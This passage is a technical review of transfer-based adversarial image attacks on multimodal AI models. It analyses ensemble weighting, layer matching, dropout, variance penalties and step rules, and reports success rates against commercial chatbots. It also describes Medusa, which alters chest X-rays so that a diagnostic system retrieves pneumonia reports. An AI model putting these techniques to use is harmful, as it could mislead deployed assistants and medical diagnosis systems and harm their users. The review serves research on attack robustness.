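Averaging outputs gives the classifier that already predicts the target label nine times as much influence as the one that does not, while averaging losses gives the second classifier ten times as much influence as the first.

Averaging gradients gives the same result as averaging losses, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The two differ only if the attacker changes the gradients before averaging them, for example by scaling them all to the same length.

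Encoders produce embeddings instead of label probabilities. Embeddings can be averaged only if they have the same length and lie in the same space, so *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) averages the losses. Most attacks on multimodal models do the same, but their cosine loss lacks the correction in the table. Raising a similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as much as raising it from 0.2 to 0.3, so the attack does not favour the surrogate with the lower similarity.

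An easily fooled surrogate can dominate the average gradient. Suppose three surrogates have gradients of +0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 for one pixel value. The average is +0.1, so a sign step raises the value, although lowering it would move two of the three surrogates closer to the target. Scaling the gradients to equal length would reduce this imbalance but would also amplify a surrogate whose gradient is mostly noise.

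### The common-weakness attack

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) was an early attempt to ask for more than a good average. Let $p_i$ now stand for the perturbation that works best on surrogate $i$ in the neighbourhood of the search. Close to it, the surrogate's loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}_i(p_i)+\tfrac12(\delta-p_i)^{\top}H_i(\delta-p_i),$$

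where the matrix $H_i$ describes how sharply the loss curves. One perturbation cannot equal every $p_i$ at once. The extra loss stays small if $\delta$ is close to each $p_i$, or if the loss surface is flat around it. The common-weakness attack encourages both, on the theory that a perturbation in a flat region near every surrogate's optimum will probably also be near the victim's.

Dong and colleagues used this attack, combined with random changes to the image's frequencies, in their untargeted test on Bard. The combination did much worse in later targeted tests, where Jia and colleagues measured success rates of 0.5% on GPT-4o and 0.4% on Gemini-2.0, far below M-Attack's. This shows that a sophisticated way of combining surrogates cannot make up for a weak objective or poorly chosen views. Flatness may still be useful, because the two methods differ in far more than how they treat the ensemble.

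### Lower weight for the fastest surrogate

FOA-Attack, the method that matches patch tokens, also changes the surrogates' weights during the run. Jia and colleagues argue that equal weights let the attack concentrate on whichever encoders are easiest to fool. At each step they divide a surrogate's current loss by its previous loss to get a ratio $r_i$. A low ratio means that the loss is falling fast. With $M$ surrogates, the weights are

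$$W_i=M\,\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{r_j/T}},$$

so they average 1, and a surrogate whose loss falls fast gets less than 1.

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights respond to changes in loss, and the response is weak at $T=1$, the value Jia and colleagues chose. Suppose one surrogate's loss falls by 10% in a single step, which is a lot in a run of several hundred steps, while the other two fall by 1%. The weights are then 0.94, 1.03 and 1.03. The first surrogate's loss would have to halve in one step to bring its weight down to 0.70.

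The rule also measures how fast each surrogate's loss is falling, when it should measure how far the loss has fallen. A surrogate whose loss has levelled off at 0.10 gets a high weight, even though the attack has little left to gain from it. With random crops, as in M-Attack, a surrogate may also look slow just because the latest crop was difficult.

Removing the weighting lowered targeted success from 81% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% on Claude-3.5. With 100 images, these are differences of two and three images. The weighting may help a little, but it can't account for much of FOA-Attack's advantage over M-Attack.

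### A few surrogates at a time from a large pool

X-Transfer saves computation by running only a few surrogates at each step, drawn from a large pool of CLIP encoders. It makes an untargeted universal perturbation, one pattern that lowers the similarity between the altered and original versions of any image.

The selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each encoder, Huang and colleagues compute

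$$U_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the encoder's loss, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has selected it, and $n$ is the total number of selections. The encoders with the highest values take part in the next step. For this attack, the loss is the similarity that the attacker wants to lower, so $R_i$ is high for encoders that still recognise the image. The square root favours encoders that the attack has seldom used. After 1,000 selections, it is 0.53 for an encoder selected 50 times and 0.37 for one selected 100 times. The attack will choose the less-used encoder unless the other one's average loss is at least 0.15 higher.

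A few encoders per step should be enough, because if the attacker picks one at random from a pool of sixteen, the expected gradient is the average over all sixteen. Each step is noisier, but over many steps the perturbation has to work on the whole pool, much as random crops make it work in many positions. In the tests on a pool of sixteen, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all of them and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0.

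Huang and colleagues tested pools of up to 64 encoders with a perturbation budget of 12/255. Their success rate is the share of a model's normal performance that the perturbation removes, so a drop in accuracy from 70% to 21% counts as a 70% success rate. The classification figures are averages over eight datasets and nine CLIP encoders outside the pool. The caption figures use a standard set of photographs.

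| Encoders in the pool | Classification by CLIP | Captions by LLaVA | Captions by BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

On classification, doubling the pool from 16 to 32 encoders added 4.4 points and doubling it again to 64 added 2.0, which is close to the halving in the linear example. On captions, both multimodal models lost more in the second doubling than in the first, so there is no sign of levelling off. The larger pools also used more encoders at each step (four, eight and sixteen), so pool size was not the only thing that changed. On questions about photographs taken by blind people, however, the perturbation from 64 encoders harmed MiniGPT-4 slightly less than the one from a single encoder.

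Huang and colleagues' own comparison suggests that most of the method's benefit comes from having a pool of encoders, although they mainly credit the loss-based measure that guides selection. A single encoder reached 48.4%, random selection from a pool of sixteen reached 66.9%, and guided selection from the same pool reached 69.2%. Random selection therefore gives 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained.

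Transfer also depends on which encoders are in the pool. Perturbations made on vision transformers transferred to convolutional encoders, but transfer in the other direction was poor. The ten encoders that the rule selected most often were mainly vision transformers, trained on several datasets. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that variety in the training data is important, although they did not test it by changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed.

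### Holding some surrogates back

An attacker can check for overfitting by fitting the perturbation to some surrogates and testing it on others.

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this idea to a medical diagnosis system. A CLIP-like retriever finds the reports in a database that most closely match a patient's X-ray, and a multimodal model writes a diagnosis based on them. The attack alters a normal chest X-ray so that the retriever finds reports of pneumonia.

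Medusa divides its surrogates into a fitting group and a held-out group, and takes gradient steps first on the fitting group and then on the held-out group. The perturbation can therefore overfit to both, so success on the held-out surrogates is not an independent estimate of transfer. A real test would use them only to measure transfer, for example to decide when to stop or which of several perturbations to keep. The printed algorithm runs the loops for the two groups one after the other, so with the reported step counts the held-out surrogates would receive 100 of the 105 updates. If the loops are nested, as the description suggests, the held-out group receives one update in six.

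Medusa also penalises disagreement within the fitting group. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of surrogate $j$'s loss with respect to its embedding of the image, and $\bar g$ the average of these gradients. The penalty is

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|g_j-\bar g\|^2.$$

The penalty is meant to favour a perturbation that affects every surrogate in the same way, but it compares vectors from different embedding spaces. Applying the same rotation to one surrogate's image and text embeddings changes the penalty, even though that surrogate's loss and pixel gradient stay the same. Comparing pixel gradients instead would avoid this, since all surrogates receive the same pixels.

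The penalty seems to have helped anyway. Shang and colleagues tested three retrievers with two language models, using 100 X-rays and a budget of 8/255. Removing the penalty lowered the attack's success by 5 to 11 points in all six combinations. They did not test the attack without the split between surrogates.

The Medusa experiments show how uneven transfer can be. When the medical model LLaVA-Med wrote the reports, a plain ensemble attack succeeded on 96% of X-rays with one retriever, 31% with another and 2% with the third, MONET. Larger budgets did not help with MONET. Medusa reached 63% with MONET, and 51% without the gradient penalty and the general-purpose CLIP surrogate. The medical surrogates must therefore have shared something useful with MONET that the plain attack failed to exploit. The split may be part of the reason, but Medusa also uses a different loss from the plain attack.

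### How O-Attack works

O-Attack combines several of these ideas and was tested on more current multimodal models than any attack discussed so far. Nie and colleagues keep the three CLIP surrogates from M-Attack and FOA-Attack but change how the attack uses them.

The attack matches the last 15 image layers and the last 5 text layers in the largest surrogate, and the last 4 image layers and the last 2 text layers in each of the two smaller ones. It applies each encoder's final normalisation and projection to all of these layers to make them comparable.

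At each late image layer, the attack computes an image score and a text score. The image score is the cosine similarity between the altered image and the target image. The text score is the altered image's similarity to a caption of the target minus its similarity to a caption of the source, so the text also pushes the image away from its original meaning. A language model writes five captions for each image beforehand. The attack joins the beginning of one caption to the end of another, which keeps the perturbation from depending on one wording.

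Dropout then adds variation inside the encoders by setting randomly chosen internal values to zero. Developers normally use it during training to prevent overfitting. Here the encoders' parameters stay fixed, but each pass omits different values, so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of each surrogate. The attack draws the probability of omitting a value at random between zero and a cap that rises steadily during the run, so the early steps use encoders close to the originals. The change is modest for the largest surrogate, whose cap rises from 0.10 to 0.15, taking the average probability from 5% to 7.5%.

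With three surrogates and ten random views per step, the attack gets 30 image scores and 30 text scores, each already averaged over the layers. For either kind of score, let $\mu$ be the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance. The attack minimises

$$-\mu+\lambda\sigma^2,$$

with the text part added at its own weight. A high mean lowers the loss, and disagreement between the scores raises it.

### What the variance penalty does

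Take three surrogates with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.70, and their variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{0.2^2+0.2^2+(-0.4)^2}{3}=0.08.$$

A second perturbation scores 0.68 on all three surrogates, so its mean is slightly lower but its variance is zero. The first perturbation's loss is $-0.70+0.08\lambda$ and the second's is $-0.68$, so the second has the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. Without the penalty, minimising the loss would select the first perturbation, which leaves one surrogate largely unaffected.

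The penalty amounts to a way of weighting the surrogates. Differentiating $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$ with respect to one of $N$ scores gives

$$\frac1N\big(1-2\lambda(s_i-\mu)\big).$$

With $\lambda=1$, the surrogates at 0.9 get a relative weight of 0.6 and the one at 0.3 gets 1.8. This rule weights a surrogate by how far behind it is, whereas FOA-Attack's rule uses how fast it is improving.

A large $\lambda$ can make the penalty work against the attack. A score more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean gets a negative weight, so the optimisation pushes it down. With $\lambda=5$, this happens to any score more than 0.1 above the mean. When $\lambda$ exceeds 7.5, three scores of 0.1, a failure on every surrogate, give a higher objective value than scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, because equal scores have no variance.

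Equal scores also don't necessarily mean that the attack has worked equally well on each surrogate. Encoders can differ in the cosine similarities they give to ordinary pairs of related images, so a score of 0.6 may be a close match for one and a weak match for another. The penalty counts that difference in scale as disagreement.

The 30 scores vary because the surrogates may differ in their average scores and because each surrogate's score changes with the crop, the caption and the dropout. The total variance is the sum of the variance from each source, so the penalty also favours perturbations that work equally well in every view. With a single surrogate, the penalty acts only on the variation between views.

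### Results on 24 models

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on 1,000 pairs of source and target images with a budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful when the victim's descriptions of the altered and target images had a similarity above 0.5. O-Attack's success rate averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 65.5% for M-Attack-V2, the best earlier method on these models. On 14 other widely used models, O-Attack averaged 81.7%, compared with 71.5% for MPCAttack.

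It came first on all 24 models, but its lead was very uneven. The table shows the ten commercial models.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack | Lead over the better rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% | 30.7 |
| Step 3.7 | 46.3% | 47.2% | 70.6% | 23.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 51.4% | 45.5% | 64.6% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 79.6% | 66.3% | 85.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.9% | 77.7% | 83.2% | 5.3 |
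| Claude 4.6 | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.8% | 76.2% | 79.7% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 3.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 59.8% | 53.6% | 62.3% | 2.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 83.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% | 1.7 |

Three models account for about 70% of O-Attack's total lead. On the other seven, the better rival method was within about six points, so O-Attack's main advantage is that it still works on models where the older methods often fail.

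On six commercial models, the perturbations also reduced average accuracy on questions about the source images from 60.7% to 16.1%, while MPCAttack reduced it to 22.0%. Any wrong answer lowers this accuracy, whether or not it fits the target image.

All these figures, including those for the rival methods, come from Nie and colleagues' own tests. Some of the model names refer to a smaller version than a reader might expect. For example, "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Flash-Lite, and "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet. The results table lists Grok 4.3, but the list of model identifiers has Grok 4.1, so it is unclear which version they tested.

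### Which parts of O-Attack matter

Nie and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured average success on six of the commercial models.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7% |
| Mean-and-variance loss, last image layer only | 59.8% |
| The same, with text | 60.7% |
| Late image layers and text, no dropout | 71.2% |
| Late image layers and dropout, no text | 64.2% |
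| Full method | 81.4% |

The parts seem to depend on one another. Adding text to the simplest version improved results by only 0.9 points, but removing it from the full method worsened them by 17.2.

The variance penalty is a sensible idea, but these experiments do not show whether it improves transfer. Every version of O-Attack in the table includes it, none of the tests sets $\lambda$ to zero, and Nie and colleagues don't report the value they used. The simplest version of O-Attack beats M-Attack by 20 points, but the new loss may not be the reason, because O-Attack also uses a different step rule and ten views per step instead of one. M-Attack-V2, which has ten views and a fourth surrogate but no variance penalty, reached 69.2% on the same six models.

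The evidence for dropout is stronger, though the size of its effect is uncertain. Removing it lowered the result by 10.2 points, but three other schedules for the cap gave 72.7%, 74.0% and 75.8%, only slightly better than no dropout. The best of these three was the chosen schedule in reverse, with a falling cap, while the other two had rising caps. The results therefore give little support to the claim that dropout should widen during the run. No test used a constant cap.

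The reduced versions and alternative schedules have whole-percentage success rates on each model, which suggests that they were tested on 100 images. The full method's rates have decimals, so they probably come from all 1,000. This difference in samples could explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it, because a version with a fourth surrogate also has whole percentages on each model and scored 82.2% overall, close to the full method. A more plausible concern is that the chosen schedule did best partly by luck. If Nie and colleagues selected it because it did best on these six models, its score on them is probably somewhat too high.

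Increasing the number of views per step from three to ten steadily improved the result from 71.7% to 81.4%. Using more surrogates also helped. One surrogate gave 60.0%, two smaller sets gave 70.3% and 74.9%, and all three gave 81.4%. A fourth, another CLIP model of the same size as one already in use but trained on different data, added only 0.8 points. Even with one surrogate, O-Attack did better than FOA-Attack with three (46.2%), so the number of surrogates cannot explain most of its advantage.

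### Agreement within one family

A perturbation that all three surrogates agree on may still fail on the victim, because the surrogates are all versions of CLIP and probably share some errors. Shared errors also make averaging less effective. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three surrogates reduces the error only as much as averaging $3/(1+2\times0.5)=1.5$ independent ones.

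Nie and colleagues derive a bound that makes the limitation clear. Suppose the victim's score is a weighted average of the surrogates' scores, with unknown weights. Let $w_i$ be each weight divided by the equal weight $1/N$, and let $\kappa$ be the average of $(w_i-1)^2$. The victim's score is then at least

$$\mu-\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma.$$

If the scores are again 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and the victim behaves exactly like the third surrogate, the relative weights are 0, 0 and 3, so $\kappa=(1+1+4)/3=2$. The bound is then $0.70-\sqrt{2\times0.08}=0.30$, which is exactly the third score. If all three scores are 0.68, the bound is 0.68 whatever the weights. Lower variance therefore protects an attacker who does not know which surrogate the victim resembles.

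But the victim may not behave like any mixture of the surrogates. Nie and colleagues add an error term to their bound for this case, but the attacker cannot put an upper limit on that term by measuring the surrogates. They acknowledge that the bound does not guarantee success on an unseen model.

The linear example with a shared family component shows the same problem more directly. There the plain average already raises every surrogate's score by the same amount, so the variance is zero and the penalty changes nothing for any $\lambda$. The limit of 0.58 on the victim remains. Disagreement would appear only if a surrogate from outside the family were added.

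Nie and colleagues argue that O-Attack does not depend on a close match between surrogate and victim, because it improved on earlier methods for all 24 models. However, its success rates range from 95.5% on LLaVA-v1.6 to 49.2% on Seed 2.0. LLaVA's image encoder is a version of CLIP, so a high rate is expected if resemblance still matters. But ByteDance, which develops Seed, may also have trained the model or prepared its images differently, and comparing two models cannot separate these explanations. A better test would attack several multimodal models that differ only in their image encoder.

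## Step rules and the number of steps

Adding views and surrogates improved transfer in several of these experiments, but it also makes every step slower. If an attack takes $T$ steps with $K$ views and $M$ surrogates, its cost per image is

$$\text{passes}=T\times K\times M.$$

With 300 steps, ten views and three surrogates, attacking one image takes 9,000 passes, each forwards and backwards through one encoder. This count excludes encoding the target, which an attack that crops the target at random has to repeat at every step.

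### Running times

Nie and colleagues timed O-Attack on one consumer graphics card, with 300 steps and three surrogates. The success rates are averages over six commercial models.

| Views per step | Passes | Time per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 86 s | 71.7% |
| 5 | 4,500 | 145 s | 75.2% |
| 8 | 7,200 | 210 s | 77.3% |
| 10 | 9,000 | 245 s | 81.4% |

Running time grows slightly more slowly than the number of passes, probably because the GPU handles large batches more efficiently. Processing 1,000 images would take nearly three days with ten views and one day with three.

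The extra time also accounts for most of O-Attack's lead over MPCAttack, which took 79 seconds and reached 69.7%. With three views, O-Attack takes about as long as MPCAttack and leads by only two points. MPCAttack was not tested with the extra time, so it is unclear how much of the larger lead it could have closed.

The formula counts only passes through the encoders. FOA-Attack needed about 284 seconds in the same test, although four attempts with one view and three surrogates require only 3,600 passes. Processing one view at a time uses the card less efficiently, and matching patches adds more work.

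Shahgir and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead, using the same three encoders and 300 steps for each attack. MPCAttack needed 56 trillion operations per image and M-Attack-V2 1,366 trillion, about 24 times as many. M-Attack-V2's ten views account for a factor of ten, and much of the rest probably comes from encoding the target and two similar images again at each step. On six open victim models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 50.5% of the time and MPCAttack 48.5%. PRAF-Attack, which also matches intermediate layers, reached 61.6% with 57 trillion operations, so the choice of objective mattered far more here than the amount of computation.

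### The sign step

Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$ of the quantity the attacker wants to raise. A small change $d$ to the pixel values raises this quantity by about $\sum_i g_{t,i}d_i$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\alpha$, each term is largest when $d_i=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t,i})$. This choice of $d$ is the sign step of the basic attack.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, which takes 300 steps of 1/255 under a budget of 16/255. Nearly all the attacks it is compared with use the same settings. A pixel value that starts unchanged can reach the edge of the budget in 16 steps, and crossing from one edge to the other takes 32. The 284 steps after the first 16, about 95% of the run, cannot make the largest change any larger. They revise the pattern,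 moving some values back as other pixels change and the attack uses new crops.

PRAF-Attack changes the target during the run. It first matches a coarse copy of the target, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again, then a copy at 112 by 112, and finally the full 224 by 224 image. This order is meant to settle the overall layout before the details, which are more likely to be specific to a surrogate.

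Older attacks on classifiers often took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. With this step size, a pixel value changes by the full budget only if its gradient has the same sign in every step. If the sign is reversed in one step, the total change is 12.8 instead of the full budget of 16.

The sign step is the best choice for a single step with an exact gradient. Random crops make the gradient noisy, and its sign can then be wrong in most steps. Suppose a pixel value's gradient is +9 in one step out of five and −1 in the others. The average is +1, so the value should rise, but sign steps lower it four times out of five. This kind of noise is plausible for vision transformers, whose gradients contain sharp spikes.

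With symmetric noise, sign steps do go the right way on average, but slowly. By the earlier estimate for M-Attack, one random crop gives the correct sign about 56% of the time. A hundred steps then produce a net movement of 12 steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 10. Even after reaching the correct edge of the budget, the value keeps wandering off and coming back. If a fraction $p$ of the steps goes the right way, its average distance from the edge settles at

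$$\alpha\,\frac{1-p}{2p-1},$$

which is 3.7 steps for $p=0.56$. Running the attack for longer does not reduce this distance, but smaller steps do.

### Momentum and Nesterov's variant

Momentum adds up the gradients before taking the sign:

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1},\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t)\big).$$

Dividing each step's gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives all the gradients the same total size, so one unusually large gradient cannot dominate. With $\beta=1$, a common choice in attacks on classifiers, old gradients keep their full weight in later steps.

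In the example with spikes, the sum of the gradients is positive 62% of the time after ten steps and more than 99% of the time after a hundred, because the sum includes the rare large values at their full size. Momentum also helps with symmetric noise. With $\beta=0.9$, it raises the share of correct signs from 56% to about 74% if the noise is independent across steps and the underlying gradient is constant.

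However, the underlying gradient does change, and momentum lags behind it. If a value's gradient points up for ten steps and then down with equal strength, momentum reverses direction on the eleventh downward step with $\beta=1$ and on the fifth with $\beta=0.9$.

Nesterov's variant tries to react sooner. It measures the gradient at the point towards which the momentum is heading:

$$g_t=\nabla J\big(x+\delta_t+\alpha\beta\,m_{t-1}\big),$$

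where $J$ is the quantity to raise and $x$ is the original image. If the momentum is about to overshoot a peak, the gradient beyond the peak already points back. Nesterov's variant still uses one gradient per step and averages out no more noise than ordinary momentum.

Taken literally, the formula's look-ahead moves a typical pixel value by about a ten-thousandth of a brightness level, even after ten steps. This is because the absolute values of each scaled gradient add up to 1 over the whole image, which may have 150,528 pixel values. But the variant has a clear effect in published tests, so the software probably divides by the average absolute value instead of the sum.

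### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also use gradients from images near the current one. At each step they add random noise $r_k$ to the current image $x_t$, average the gradients at $N$ such points, and subtract the gradient at $x_t$ itself:

$$v_t=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla J(x_t+r_k)-\nabla J(x_t).$$

They call this difference the gradient variance, although it is not a variance in the statistical sense. The next step adds it to the new gradient:

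$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+\frac{g_t+v_{t-1}}{\|g_t+v_{t-1}\|_1}.$$

Correcting today's gradient with yesterday's difference looks odd, but the sum shows why it works. Write $\bar g_t$ for the average gradient around $x_t$, set $\beta=1$, and ignore the scaling. Starting from $g_0$, the terms are then

$$g_0+(g_1+\bar g_0-g_0)+(g_2+\bar g_1-g_1)+\dots+(g_t+\bar g_{t-1}-g_{t-1})=g_t+\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\bar g_k.$$

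In variance tuning, every single-point gradient except the newest cancels, so the method is close to ordinary momentum on smoothed gradients. A gradient spike at one point but not around it affects only one step, whereas ordinary momentum would carry it into later steps.

Wang and He tested the method with untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, taking ten steps with a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for images made on Inception-v3. The last victim model had adversarial examples in its training data.

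| Step rule | Gradients per step | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | 100% | 43.6% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| Nesterov | 1 | 100% | 51.7% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 21 | 100% | 71.7% | 60.2% | 32.8% |
| Nesterov with variance tuning | 21 | 100% | 76.5% | 66.0% | 35.0% |

All four step rules fooled the surrogate every time, so the surrogate's success rate could not have predicted that their success rates on Inception-v4 would differ by up to 33 points. Nesterov's variant added eight points to the success rate on Inception-v4 but almost nothing on the adversarially trained victim. Variance tuning helped on every victim.

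The comparison is unequal, though, because variance tuning computes 20 extra gradients per step. Giving momentum 21 times as many steps would equalise the number of gradients, but more steps might harm transfer. A better control would compute the 20 extra gradients on random crops or shifts. Variance tuning computes its extra gradients at nearby points that can differ by up to 24/255 in each pixel value, more than the perturbation budget allows, so it resembles an average over noisy views.

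### Adam

Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, keeps one running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad q_t=\beta_2q_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{q_t}}\Big).$$

All operations apply to each pixel value separately, and the formulas omit a correction for the first few steps. If both $\beta$s are zero, the ratio is $g_t/|g_t|$, so Adam becomes the sign step. Otherwise the ratio depends on how consistent the gradient is across steps. A constant gradient gives 1 or −1, whatever its size, while a gradient that keeps changing sign gives a value near zero.

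For the pixel with occasional spikes, the average gradient is 1 and the average square is 17, so Adam typically moves it by about $1/\sqrt{17}\approx0.24$ of a full step, in the right direction. Adam therefore takes smaller steps on pixels with noisy gradients than an update using the sign of the momentum, which always moves by a full step.

O-Attack uses Adam, but Nie and colleagues did not test it with sign steps, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

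### Steps that can only shrink

In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attribute a drop in transfer at higher step counts to the sign step. They made untargeted examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on Inception-v3. With plain sign steps, the attack succeeded on 37.1% of images after two steps but on only 15.5% after twenty.

To explain the drop, they rewrite the sign as $g_i/|g_i|$. This makes the sign step ordinary gradient ascent with a separate step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$, for each pixel value $i$. Near a peak the gradient approaches zero, so this step size grows, but under standard theory it should shrink. For example, if a pixel value's best level is 10.5 and each step is 1, the value alternates between 10 and 11 forever.

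They propose monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes (MDCS). In the momentum version, each pixel value gets a multiplier that starts at $d_{0,i}=1$ and can never rise:

$$d_{t,i}=\min\Big(\frac{1}{|m_{t,i}|},\,d_{t-1,i}\Big),\qquad \delta_{t+1,i}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_{t,i}+\alpha_t\,d_{t,i}\,m_{t,i}\big).$$

Working through the minimum gives a simpler description. The multiplier is 1 divided by the largest momentum that this value has had so far, or by 1 if the momentum has never exceeded 1. The movement is therefore

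$$\alpha_t\,\frac{m_{t,i}}{\max\big(1,\ \max_{s\le t}|m_{s,i}|\big)}.$$

Suppose a pixel value's momentum is 2, then 4, then 1. MDCS moves the value by a full step, a full step and a quarter step, while using the sign of the momentum would give three full steps. If the gradient always points the same way and old gradients hardly fade, the momentum reaches a new maximum every time, so MDCS always takes full steps. It therefore shortens the steps only for pixels whose gradients fluctuate.

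The method uses an idea from AMSGrad, a version of Adam that replaces the running average of squared gradients with its largest value so far. In Adam, this average can fall after a pixel's gradients shrink, which increases that pixel's step size again. AMSGrad prevents this increase.

As printed, the MDCS formula has the same scaling problem as Nesterov's variant. The absolute values of the momentum sum to at most 10 after ten steps, so no more than nine of its 150,528 entries, one for each pixel value, could exceed 1. The multiplier would stay at 1 almost everywhere, and the perturbation would average well below a hundredth of a brightness level. An attack that weak could not produce the reported success rates, so the experiments must have used a different scaling.

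### What the convergence rate guarantees

Tao and colleagues prove that the momentum version converges at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt T)$:

$$J(x^*)-J(\bar x_T)\le O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big).$$

Here $x^*$ is the image within the budget with the highest surrogate loss, and $\bar x_T$ is the average of the images from all $T$ steps. Taking four times as many steps halves the guaranteed gap.

The proof makes several assumptions.

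- The loss is concave within the budget. A concave function curves downwards everywhere, like a dome, so it has no false peaks.
- The gradient is bounded: its absolute values never add up to more than some number $M$.
- The step size falls as $\alpha_t=\gamma/\sqrt t$.
- The weight of old gradients also fades during the run, as $\beta_t=\beta\lambda^{t-1}$ with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ below 1.

Tao and colleagues call concavity a mild assumption because the budget is small and a successful attack raises the loss. But a loss can rise while curving upwards, so a successful attack is no evidence of concavity. Their experiments also depart from the theorem, because they use a constant $\alpha_t$ and keep the last image instead of the average.

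Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would be empty for realistic runs. The supplement to *The Power of Decaying Steps* gives the bound in full. For an image with $n$ pixel values, its main terms are

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\Big(\frac{nBG^2}{2\gamma}+2\gamma B^2\Big),$$

where $B>1$ limits the size of the momentum and $G$ limits the distance between two images within the budget. Choosing the best possible $\gamma$ brings the sum down to $2MG\sqrt{n}\,B^{3/2}/\sqrt T$. Yet the bound on the gradient already implies that the loss of two images within the budget differs by at most $2\varepsilon M$. Since $G$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, the theorem says nothing new until $T$ exceeds $4n$, which is about 600,000 steps for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The experiments took ten.

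The rate also applies only to the surrogate. As the surrogate's gap closes, the perturbation approaches the surrogate's optimum, and the victim's loss approaches its value at that point, which no step rule can change. In the linear example with one surrogate, a single step reaches the surrogate's exact optimum, but the effect on the victim is only a fifth of that of a white-box attack.

### What MDCS achieved

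The main experiments used 1,000 images, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Tao and colleagues added MDCS to ordinary momentum and to two stronger attacks: MEF, which averages gradients from nearby images, and OPS, which applies random transformations. The table shows untargeted success with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 59.4% | 36.3% | 12.5% | 23.1% |
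| with MDCS | 67.2% | 41.3% | 13.4% | 23.3% |
| MEF | 94.9% | 91.2% | 65.3% | 81.1% |
| with MDCS | 96.4% | 93.4% | 58.7% | 78.8% |
| OPS | 98.0% | 98.2% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| with MDCS | 98.9% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% |

MDCS clearly improved momentum on the two convolutional networks but barely helped it on the two transformers, and it made MEF worse on both transformers. The paper's claim of consistent improvement is therefore too strong. Against eight defences and specially trained models, adding MDCS to momentum changed success by −1.2 to +3.7 points.

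MDCS used a base step two to four times as large as the one for ordinary momentum. Tao and colleagues report no run of ordinary momentum with equally large steps, so some of the gain may come from step size alone. They chose the multiple by a search that, according to the supplement, measured success on Inception-v3, which is also one of the victim models in the table.

The results are more favourable on image-text retrieval, where an attack succeeds if a model no longer ranks the correct caption first for an image. With a budget of 8/255, adding MDCS to three existing attacks improved transfer between four models by 0.2 to 8.2 points in every combination tested. Two of the models are versions of CLIP, so these tests are closer to attacks on multimodal models than the classifier tests.

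Tao and colleagues also attacked two multimodal models that answer questions, LLaVA-1.5 and a Prismatic model, but only with full access to their image encoders. MDCS had no effect on LLaVA for plain questions. On the Prismatic model, MDCS increased the accuracy loss from 30.9 to 34.1 points. Whether MDCS improves transfer to an unseen chatbot remains untested.

### Does better optimisation help transfer?

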